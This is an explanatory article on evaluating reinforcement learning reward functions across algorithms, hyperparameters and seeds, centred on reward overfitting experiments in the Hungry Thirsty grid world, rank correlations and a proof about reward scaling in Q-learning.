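# How to evaluate reward functions across reinforcement learning algorithms, hyperparameters and random seeds

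## What a reward function test measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers, and a person usually writes it. To test a reward function, designers train an agent on it and look at what the agent does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop of proposing a reward, training on it, evaluating the behaviour, and revising the reward. In one run of that loop, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that has to press a button. After a million steps of training on each, task success was 89% with the best reward and 0% with the worst.

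The scores of 89% and 0% measure how well two trained agents performed, which depends on the reward function but also on the training algorithm, its settings, the number of training steps and luck. From these two scores alone, we can't tell whether the reward function that scored 0% would have done well with another algorithm or with ten times the training.

### The parts of a training run

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, uses the example of a grid of cells with a goal in one of them. The *state* is the cell the agent is in. The *actions* are moves in the four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which here is −1 until it reaches the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. A seven-step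 route has a return of −7 and a twelve-step route has a return of −12, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortest routes.

Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and work with the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.90 if the discount factor γ is 0.99, as 0.11 if γ is 0.8, and as 0.001 if γ is 0.5. Knox recommends calculating the delay at which a reward has lost 90% of its value, which is about 22 steps for γ = 0.9 and 229 steps for γ = 0.99. The choice of γ can change which policy is optimal, meaning which has the highest expected return. Suppose one loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while another gives 0 and then 2. Repeating the first loop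 forever is better if γ is below 0.5, and repeating the second is better if γ is above 0.5.

The agent also needs a way to learn. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, use a standard algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm corrects the entry:

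$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here α is the *learning rate*, the share of the old entry that the new evidence replaces. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 3 and γ is 0.99, the new evidence is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the entry to 2.20, and a rate of 0.5 moves it to 2.99.

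An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out about the others. So with a small probability ε, the *exploration rate*, the agent takes a random action instead. With ε at 0.1, a run of 200 steps contains about 20 random actions.

Singh and colleagues also fill the table with small random values at the start, and the environment has some randomness too. All of this comes from a random number generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts it. Two seeds give two different agents even when everything else is the same, so you can't learn much from one training run.

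Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor. A *learner* is an algorithm together with all its hyperparameters and its training budget. A *run* is one training of one learner on one reward function with one seed.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Singh and colleagues invented a small test world that researchers on reward design still use. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly modified version, in which an agent spends 200 steps in a grid of 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 cells, with walls between some of them. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has six actions: four moves, eat and drink. Eating removes hunger for only one step, and it works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. On each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and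 it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The state consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so the larger grid has at most 36 × 4 = 144 states.

The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It has to travel between the food and the water, because if it stays at the food it soon becomes thirsty and can no longer eat. In the larger grid, the food and water are 5 to 16 steps apart, depending on which corners they are in. An agent that isn't thirsty when it leaves the water has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still not being thirsty after 5 steps, and a 19% chance after 16.

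A reward function for this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is hungry but not thirsty, c when it is thirsty but not hungry, and d when it is neither. The best list that Singh and colleagues found for their original version was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5].

The *task metric* measures what the designer wants and is separate from any such list. Here it is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry, and a trained agent's result on this metric is its *task score*. The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task metric exactly. Other lists depart from it, usually because the designer hopes to speed up learning by rewarding intermediate progress such as drinking, a practice called reward shaping.

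### Why an agent's own reward cannot grade it

Suppose a designer tries [0, 0.5, 1, 1] to encourage drinking, and the resulting agent stands at the water and drinks for all 200 steps. It is always hungry but hardly ever thirsty, so it collects a total reward between 90 and 100. A second agent, trained on [0, 0, 1, 1], learns to go back and forth between the corners and eats on 60 steps, which earns it 60. Grading each agent by its own reward function would rank the first agent higher, even though its task score is zero.

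The comparison was circular, because a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour also gives a high score to an agent that behaves that way. Totals from two sound reward functions can't be compared either, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. For example, [0, 0, 10, 10] has the same optimal policies as [0, 0, 1, 1] but gives ten times as much reward for identical behaviour.

Some researchers do use the circular measure. Knox reports that, of eight autonomous driving papers with shaped rewards, three gave performance as accumulated reward. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoids this by training agents on a redesigned reward and plotting their progress by what they earn under the original one.

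A separate task metric is necessary, but it can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the score that ships with each benchmark as its metric and hid it from the language model that wrote the rewards. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies passed 75% of that score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies got comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. There were only two raters, both from the research team, but rocking in place is clearly not walking. Hungry Thirsty avoids this problem because its designers could define success themselves. Booth and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the metric is hard to write down for many real tasks, and that their method would not carry over easily to them.

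### The reward design problem

With the two functions apart, the designer's problem has a short statement. Write M for the task metric, A for the learner, and π with the subscripts R and A for the policy that learner A produces when it trains on reward function R. The designer wants

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,M(\tau)\,\big], \qquad \tau \sim \pi_{R,A}$$

The formula is easiest to read as a procedure. The experimenter trains A on a candidate R, lets the resulting policy act, and records the sequence of states and actions, τ. The experimenter then computes M for τ, which in the running example is the number of steps without hunger. After repeating this many times with new seeds and new positions for the food and water, the experimenter averages the results. The experimenter does the same for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest average. Singh and colleagues did this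 for 3,240 reward functions.

The formula includes the learner A because R affects the task score only through the policy that A learns from it. The best R may therefore differ from one learner to another, and a claim such as "this reward function is the best of the fifty" is incomplete unless it names the learner. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explicitly treats the set of optimal reward functions as a function of the agent, the environment and the designer's objective.

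A tester therefore has to decide whether to fix A, tune it for each reward or average over it, and the choice can change which reward wins. For example, reward P might score 80 with a low learning rate and 20 with a high one, while reward Q scores 60 and 50. A tester who uses only the low rate picks P. So does one who uses the best setting for each reward, as Singh and colleagues did with the learning rate and exploration rate. A tester who averages over the two settings picks Q, by 55 to 50. All three calculations are correct, but they evaluate the rewards for different learners.

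The result also depends on when performance is measured. Singh and colleagues count the agent's steps without hunger over its whole life of 75,000 steps, including early learning, and Booth and colleagues sum the metric over all of training. Both methods favor rewards that teach quickly. Scoring only the final policy would remove that advantage, which is appropriate if training time doesn't matter.

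### Whether the reward should depend on the learner

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, would regard much of this search as a misuse of reward. Booth and colleagues quote their rule that the reward signal should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Hints about good behaviour belong in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. On this view, a reward function defines a problem, which stays the same whichever algorithm tries to solve it. In Knox's terms, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states together rank all possible policies, and the ranking doesn't depend on learning.

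Researchers compare algorithms by training them on a shared reward function. If someone tuned that reward until one algorithm did well, the comparison favours that algorithm. Booth and colleagues give the example of an ablation study, in which a researcher removes a component to see whether it helped. A drop in the score may only mean that the reward suited the version with the component.

Singh, Lewis and Barto instead define the best reward function for a given agent as the one that leads that agent to the highest fitness. In their grid world, fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. The best of their 3,240 candidate reward functions also took thirst into account, although drinking does not itself add fitness. Every candidate that beat the best reward function that ignored thirst gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. The difference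 had to be small, about 0.04, because with larger differences some agents stayed free of thirst far more of the time but did not eat often enough.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain that this should happen because real agents have limits that a suitable reward can make up for. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and cannot see a worm until it stands on it. The designer wants the bird to eat worms. A bird rewarded only for eating found fewer than one worm per 10,000 steps, while random movement found 60. The best reward function in the search put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. With that reward the bird found 745 worms, compared with 1,153 for an agent that could keep track of where it had already looked. That reward worked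 far better for this bird than rewarding only eating, even though its large weight on novelty does not reflect what the designer wants.

How much the two views conflict depends on how limited the learner is. In another of the worm experiments, the bird could see everything but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the task sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. At depths of eight or more, no substitute reward did better than rewarding the bird only for worms. At depth zero, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. Substitute rewards helped at depths in between, and practical learners also fall between these extremes. Following Sutton and Barto's rule does not hurt a perfect learner's performance, but it may greatly hurt an imperfect one's. Sutton and Barto don't always follow the rule themselves, since, as Booth and colleagues point out, their textbook adds an exploration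 bonus to one agent's reward.

Bratman and colleagues trace the disagreement to two uses of the word "reward", for evaluating behaviour and for guiding it. Booth and colleagues therefore propose defining the reward function twice, once as part of the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. The discount factor is already used in both ways, and Knox distinguishes the one that defines how to score a policy from the lower one that a programmer sets to keep training stable. In Hungry Thirsty, the problem's reward function would be [0, 0, 1, 1], and [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] would be a candidate hyperparameter setting for one kind of Q-learning agent. As with a learning rate, a setting that works for that agent may not work for others.

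Each position calls for a different test. If the reward function is a statement of the problem, the tester examines its optimal policy, which a planning method can compute without training in a grid this small. Training is a poor test here because a weak algorithm can also cause a low task score. If the reward function is guidance for a particular agent, training is the only test. The tester trains that agent over many seeds, with the settings and budget it will have in use, and grades it by the task metric. The result applies only to that agent.

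The double definition requires both tests, and the second must be repeated whenever the learner changes. Knox suggests plotting the returns from the true and shaped rewards side by side during training, so that a designer can see if they diverge. Anyone who wants to recommend a reward function to people who use their own algorithms has to train a range of learners.

Most tests don't count the computation used to find a good guiding reward. Bratman and colleagues count it because the designer could have given the same computation to the agent, for instance for deeper planning with the plain reward. They call it weak mitigation if a better reward exists, and strong mitigation if searching for one improves performance more than giving that computation to the agent. A tester who tries 3,240 reward functions and compares an agent trained on the best one with an untuned agent trained on [0, 0,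 1, 1] has shown weak mitigation at most.

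## How far results depend on the learner

Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, 22 said they had refined it this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process: they wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

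Tuning a reward function can take dozens of adjustments. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the help of an alignment score and 50 times without it. They didn't train any agents between changes.

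Practitioners often start from a reward function that someone else wrote, as 15 of the 24 surveyed by Booth and colleagues had done. If that person adjusted the reward to suit one learner, the next user may get poor results with a different learner.

### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call this problem reward overfitting, by analogy with supervised learning, where a model overfits if it performs better than another model on the training examples but worse on new ones. In their version, reward functions replace models and *learning contexts* replace examples. A learning context is a learner together with the environment it trains in.

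Write D for the whole range of learning contexts that matter and D₁ for the few that the designer used. The reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ for which both of these hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D}}[M(\tau)]$$

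As before, M is the task metric and τ is the record of what a trained agent does. The first inequality means r₁ has the higher average task score in the contexts the designer used, so a designer who compares the two rewards there will pick r₁. The second means r₂ has the higher average over the whole range. If only the second holds, r₁ is just a worse reward function, and the designer's test would have shown it.

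In the previous section, reward P scored 80 with a low learning rate and 20 with a high one, while reward Q scored 60 and 50. If D₁ contains only the low rate and D contains both rates equally, P is overfit to the low rate in this sense, because it scores higher than Q on D₁ but lower on average over D.

That verdict depends on how much weight each context gets in D. If 90% of the people who will use the reward have the low rate, P averages 74 and Q averages 59, so P is not overfit. The two rewards have equal averages when the low rate has a weight of 60%. A claim that a reward function is overfit must therefore include a description of D. It should also include a margin, because the definition sets no minimum, so a reward that is ahead by one step on D₁ and behind by one step on D counts as overfit.

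Booth and colleagues tested three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some reward functions do well with one learner and badly with another. The second is that the best reward function changes with the learner. The strongest is that the whole ranking of reward functions changes so much that results with one learner are almost no help in predicting results with another.

### Kendall's rank correlation

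Raw task scores are hard to compare across learners, because one learner may do better than another with every reward function. Booth and colleagues instead compare rankings of the reward functions, using Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (unrelated to the τ above).

Take three reward functions, A, B and C. With one learner the order from best to worst is A, B, C, and with another it is B, A, C. That gives three pairs to check. A beats C with both learners, and so does B, so two pairs agree. A beats B with only one of the learners, so that pair disagrees. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

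$$\tau = \frac{2 - 1}{3} = 0.33$$

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. A τ of 0 means that as many pairs agree as disagree, which is the average for unrelated rankings. When there are no ties, the share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.12 means that 56% of pairs come out in the same order with both learners, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Booth and colleagues use a version called τ-b, which allows for ties. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the formula:

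$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

P and Q are now the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, X is the number of pairs that tie only in the first ranking, and Y is the number that tie only in the second. If A and B tie with the second learner, P = 2, Q = 0, X = 0 and Y = 1, so τ-b is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

The measure ignores how far apart the scores are. Swapping two rewards that score 50 and 49 lowers τ as much as swapping two that score 50 and 2. It also gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, although a designer only wants to know which rewards are good.

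### Changing the discount factor or the learning rate

For the largest experiment, Booth and colleagues set each of the four numbers in [a, b, c, d] to one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that would obviously keep the agent at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained four kinds of Q-learning agent on each of these, ten times per kind, for a total of about 208,000 runs. The standard agent had a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a learning rate α of 0.05. Two others differed only in γ, which was 0.8 or 0.5, and the fourth differed only in α, which was 0.25.

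The task score was the number of steps without hunger over all of training, which lasted 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each. A score of 100,000 therefore means an average of 50 steps without hunger per episode.

The evidence strongly supports the first claim. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives a small positive reward when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and a penalty in every other state. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on it 1,000 times at each of two discount factors (γ). With γ at 0.8, the 90% interval for the mean score was 86,653 to 101,922, or 43 to 51 steps without hunger per episode. With γ at 0.99, it was 4,965 to 20,234, or 2 to 10 steps. The two intervals are far apart even though they are Hoeffding bounds, which rely only on an assumed range of scores and the number of runs and are wider than most intervals.

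Changing one hyperparameter can also turn one of the best reward functions in a large search into a nearly useless one. The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] came second out of 5,196 with the discount factor γ at 0.99, and it averaged about 50 steps per episode over 1,000 new runs. With γ at 0.5, it averaged 5.

The evidence that the best reward changes with the learner is more mixed. A different reward function ranked first at each of the four settings in the ten-run search. Booth and colleagues then compared the winner at one setting with the top three from another, testing each over 1,000 runs at the winner's setting. The winner was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the same reward function from another setting, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had won with γ at 0.99. The table gives the average number of steps without hunger per episode in the 1,000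 new runs, calculated from the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Setting | Winner of the ten-run search | Steps with that winner | Steps with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 49 |
| γ = 0.8, α = 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 44 | 54 |
| γ = 0.5, α = 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49 | 50 |
| γ = 0.99, α = 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38 | 27 |

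A designer who picked [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] with γ at 0.99 could have switched to either of the other discount factors and done at least as well as with the reward that the search picked there. The search picked its reward at γ = 0.8 partly because of luck in that reward's first ten runs. The designer would have done worse than the search's pick only at the higher learning rate. So at least one reward function was robust to large changes in the discount factor, while [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] was not, and a test at γ = 0.99 alone can't show this difference because both did equally well there.

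For the third claim, Booth and colleagues calculated τ-b over all 5,196 rewards for four pairs of settings. The table below shows these results alongside those for different algorithms. The last column gives the approximate share of reward pairs ranked in the same order with both learners, ignoring ties.

| Learners compared | Number of rewards | τ-b | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
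| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Booth and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as uncorrelated and values below 0.2 as weakly correlated, and conclude that rankings hardly carry over from one setting to another. Rankings do carry over slightly between hyperparameter settings, where three of the four correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero.

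Booth and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the fourth correlation, which looks wrong. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the rankings were unrelated. With unrelated rankings of 5,196 items, τ would rarely be more than 0.02 from zero, so a τ of 0.04 should have a p-value far below 0.001. They have released their code and data, so anyone who needs the exact correlations can recalculate them.

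### Changing the algorithm

Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning, DDQN (double deep Q-network), A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on the 6 × 6 grid. DDQN replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. A2C and PPO train one network to choose actions and another to estimate returns, and PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy.

Each run of a neural network algorithm took 3 to 11 minutes, which was too slow for testing 5,196 reward functions. The experiment therefore used 107 reward functions that human experts had written in a separate study. It ran each algorithm ten times on each reward function, for 5,000 episodes per run.

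Again, some rewards did well with one algorithm and failed with another. Agents trained on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, or 46 per episode. With A2C they averaged 107 steps over the whole of training. In 30 new runs per algorithm the gap shrank, but it remained large, with an interval of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. (A negative number of steps is impossible, but Hoeffding bounds get very loose with only 30 runs.)

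The best reward function for both PPO and A2C was [0, 0, 1, 1], the plain task metric. It scored at least as high as the other 106, most of which the experts had written to help an agent learn faster. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only what you want achieved, at least for PPO and A2C in this grid. The result doesn't extend to DDQN, for which [0, 0, 1, 1] was not among the nine best.

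The six correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, and only the one between PPO and A2C was clearly different from zero. With 107 items, unrelated rankings would often give correlations between −0.13 and 0.13, so the other five could reflect a weak relationship or none.

The overall rank correlations also don't show how much the algorithms agree about the best rewards. Plots in the appendix of Booth and colleagues' paper highlight nine top rewards for each algorithm. PPO and A2C share seven of the nine, A2C and DDQN share three, and PPO and DDQN share four, although their overall τ-b is −0.04. If the rankings were unrelated, two lists of nine out of 107 would share fewer than one reward on average. Three reward functions, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], [0, 0, 5.5, 10] and [−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1], are on all three lists.

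Finding a reward function that works with several algorithms is therefore easier than you would expect from the correlations. Most of the differences between the algorithms' rankings must be in the order of the mediocre and bad rewards, which rarely matters. But a designer who tests with only one algorithm still can't tell which of its nine best rewards are also among the best for the others.

Some of the disagreement may also come from mistakes in the rewards. Booth and colleagues required the 107 rewards to have the right optimal policy only when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but training also includes opposite corners. If the optimal policy for a reward is to stay at the water, an algorithm that optimises the reward better may get a lower task score. That would be a fault in the reward function rather than overfitting to a learner, and a designer can find it before any training.

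### How much of the disagreement is noise

Averages over ten runs contain sampling error, which lowers the rank correlation between learners even if the choice of learner makes no difference. Suppose two reward functions would average 50 and 52 over infinitely many runs with either of two learners, and each ten-run average has a standard error of 5. The better reward function then comes out ahead in about 61% of ten-run comparisons. The two learners give the same order, right or wrong, with probability 0.61² + 0.39², or about 52%. This gives a τ of about 0.05, similar to the published values, even though the true rankings are identical.

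Many of the 13.5 million pairs among the 5,196 rewards are probably about as close as this, because the rewards come from a fine grid of values. Hungry Thirsty also has considerable noise, because each new agent gets a random one of the 12 placements of food and water in the corners, and some placements make the task much harder than others. Ten runs can't cover all 12 placements.

Noise is unlikely to explain everything, since many other pairs are far apart. If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve and half of the variation among ten-run averages is noise, identical true rankings would still give a τ of 0.33. Noise would have to make up about 80% of the variation to bring τ down to 0.12, and about 94% to bring it down to 0.04. These percentages are rough because the real scores don't follow a bell curve. Booth and colleagues didn't report the correlation between two separate batches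 of runs with the same learner, which would be the obvious control.

Without that control, we can't tell from the low correlations how much the true ranking of rewards changes from one learner to the next. But in this grid, a ranking from ten runs with one learner was a very poor guide to a ranking from ten runs with another. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for designing rewards by trial and error, because designers often choose a reward based on fewer than ten runs.

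### Experts designing rewards by hand

To find out whether people overfit rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning from four American research universities. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could, choosing the reward function, the algorithm (DDQN, PPO or A2C) and the hyperparameters. The first 12 worked on the 6 × 6 grid. After many of them struggled, the other 18 worked on the 4 × 4 grid.

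The participants worked in a notebook that plotted the task score, the return under their own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. They had to train at least three agents, and five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination. The researchers then retrained agents with the submitted combinations. Everyone received $40, and the ten participants whose combinations scored highest in the retraining got another $10.

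Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 28 of the 30 tried at least two. All but one (97%) used reward shaping, although the task did not require it, since any of the three algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting by training DDQN, PPO and A2C, with standard hyperparameters, on every reward that a participant had tried. They counted the participant's final choice as overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat it by more than 20,000 steps without hunger, averaged over ten runs. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes, so the threshold is 4 steps per episode. The test covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in at least the easy placements. By this standard, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted.

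The difference was sometimes very large. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031.

The 68% figure is hard to accept as a rate of overfitting, though, because some participants could have failed by chance. With about three earlier rewards and three algorithms, a typical participant's final choice had to survive nine comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of going against the final choice by luck, 37% of participants would fail without having overfit. If the chance were 10%, 61% would. The threshold of 20,000 gives limited protection, because ten-run averages can change by much more than that. When Booth and colleagues reran DDQN with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], its average fell by about 93,000. They had picked that reward for its extreme gap, so most averages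 will change less.

The criterion would be too strict even with perfect measurements. A final reward might score 60 with all three algorithms, while an earlier one scores 90 with DDQN and 20 with the other two. The final reward is the better choice for general use, with an average of 60 against 43, but the criterion counts it as overfit because it scores lower with DDQN. Under the formal definition it is not overfit, since it scores higher on average over D.

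The test also discards the participant's own algorithm and hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues didn't check the first part of the definition, that the chosen reward did better with the learner the designer used, so some of the 15 may have picked a reward that was worse with their own learner too. This mistake would be easy to make in the 55 minutes available. On the researchers' computer, a full DDQN run took about 3 minutes and a full A2C run about 8½. That allows between 6 and 17 full runs, so most participants can't have repeated each combination more than once or twice.

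The instructions also gave participants a reason to tailor their rewards to the learner. The researchers promised to train each submitted reward with the submitted algorithm and hyperparameters, and paid a bonus based on the result. Tailoring the reward was therefore consistent with the task, and is a mistake only if someone later uses that reward with a different learner.

A better measure, in an appendix, averages each reward's score over DDQN, PPO and A2C. It counts a participant's final choice as overfit if a reward they tried earlier averaged over 20,000 more. One participant submitted [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1], which averaged 8,793, after trying [−1, −0.1, 0, 1], which averaged 35,367. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. The 24 seem to include the two people who tried only one reward and so couldn't be counted as overfitting. Without them, the figure is 11 of 22 (50%).

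The averaged measure is closer to the second inequality and less affected by a single lucky result, but it still leaves out the first inequality and takes the best of several alternatives with noisy scores. It supports the more modest conclusion that about half of these participants had already tried a reward that seemed clearly better for general use than the one they submitted. An hour of trial and error with one or two learners didn't help them recognise it.

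### Evidence from other tasks

All of these results come from one small grid, in which the reward can depend only on hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues list this as a limitation, and nobody seems to have repeated the correlation experiment in a second environment. Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty again in 2025, but they studied how 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions.

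The closest thing to an extension is *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024). They used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad, with landing time as the task metric. They paired one PPO hyperparameter with one reward weight at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents at each of the 10,000 combinations. They then mapped the task metric across the combinations and traced how the best reward weight changes with the hyperparameter.

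The best weight for distance to the pad changed a great deal with the hyperparameters, and the best weight for velocity changed less. The best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly close to zero. Dierkes and colleagues also found ranges of reward weights that gave poor results at every hyperparameter value they tried. So in LunarLander, a designer needs to retest some parts of a reward function with each new learner but can rule out certain values without retesting.

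Dierkes and colleagues then ran an automatic search over the reward weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, or both together. They did this with PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, another neural network algorithm), and in three environments besides LunarLander. In one of these, Humanoid, a simulated robot has to walk as far as possible. PPO scored 4,196 on Humanoid with the default settings, 4,464 after tuning only the reward weights, 4,826 after tuning only the hyperparameters, and 5,433 after tuning both.

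A joint search would beat tuning the reward or the hyperparameters alone even if the two were independent, because it improves both. Its win therefore doesn't show that they depend on each other, although it has been taken as evidence that they do. A fairer check is to compare the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains. For PPO on Humanoid, the separate gains of 268 and 630 add up to 898, and the joint search gained 1,237, which suggests that the right reward and the right hyperparameters help each other. For SAC, the separate gains add up to 3,619, but the joint search gained only 2,760. In Ant, another walking task, the joint search with PPO did no better than tuning the hyperparameters alone. The LunarLander maps are better evidence of dependence, because they show the best reward weight changing with the hyperparameters.

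How much the choice of reward function matters also depends on the learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest learner, PPO with default settings, for its robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward function, which hides the differences between rewards. When every reward scores close to 100%, their ranking is mostly noise, so a low rank correlation with a weaker learner would be no cause for concern. The benchmark uses one fixed learner for each group of tasks, so it can't show whether the rewards that did best with default PPO would still do best with another learner that also finds the tasks hard.

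## Why a reward works with one learner and fails with another

When a reward function works with one learner and fails with another, the cause is often the size of the rewards, their average level, how many steps away they are, or how often the agent comes across one. For a tabular Q-learning agent, you can work out the effect of each by hand. These calculations explain some of the odd results from Hungry Thirsty and suggest what to expect when a neural network replaces the table.

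### Multiplying every reward by a constant

When the learning rate is high, large rewards are no less likely than small ones to let the simplest learner converge in the available time. Booth and colleagues suggested the opposite when introducing their experiments, that large rewards might make convergence less likely. Their conjecture sounds plausible because larger rewards cause larger corrections.

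Take two Q-learning agents that explore ε-greedily, use the same random numbers and start with zeros throughout their tables. One trains on a reward function R and the other on kR, where k is a positive constant. The second agent's table is then always k times the first agent's table, and the proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, because k × 0 = 0. Suppose it is true before some step. The same action then has the highest entry in both tables, so both agents take the same action and reach the same new state. The first receives r and the second kr, and the second agent's new entry is

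$$(1-\alpha)\,kQ(s,a) + \alpha\big[kr + \gamma \max_b kQ(s',b)\big] = k\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big]\Big\}$$

This is k times the first agent's new entry, so the claim still holds after the step. The two agents therefore behave identically throughout training, whatever the learning rate α. With α at 0.1, a first reward of 1 raises an entry to 0.1 and a first reward of 10 raises it to 1, but the same action has the highest entry for both agents.

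Pairs of reward functions that differ only in scale could provide the noise control missing from the Hungry Thirsty correlations. The 5,196 reward functions include hundreds of these pairs, such as [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 1]. If the Q-tables started at zero, any gap between the ten-run averages of such a pair is due only to noise, and anyone with the published data can measure it.

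The proof fails if the tables start at another value. Training on kR from an initial value Q₀ is the same as training on R from Q₀/k. Suppose every entry starts at 5, the largest reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. No policy is worth more than 100, so 5 is a low starting value. If the designer divides all rewards by 100, the agent behaves as if the rewards were unchanged and every entry had started at 500. Each time it tries an action, that action's entry then falls, so it keeps switching to actions it has tried less.

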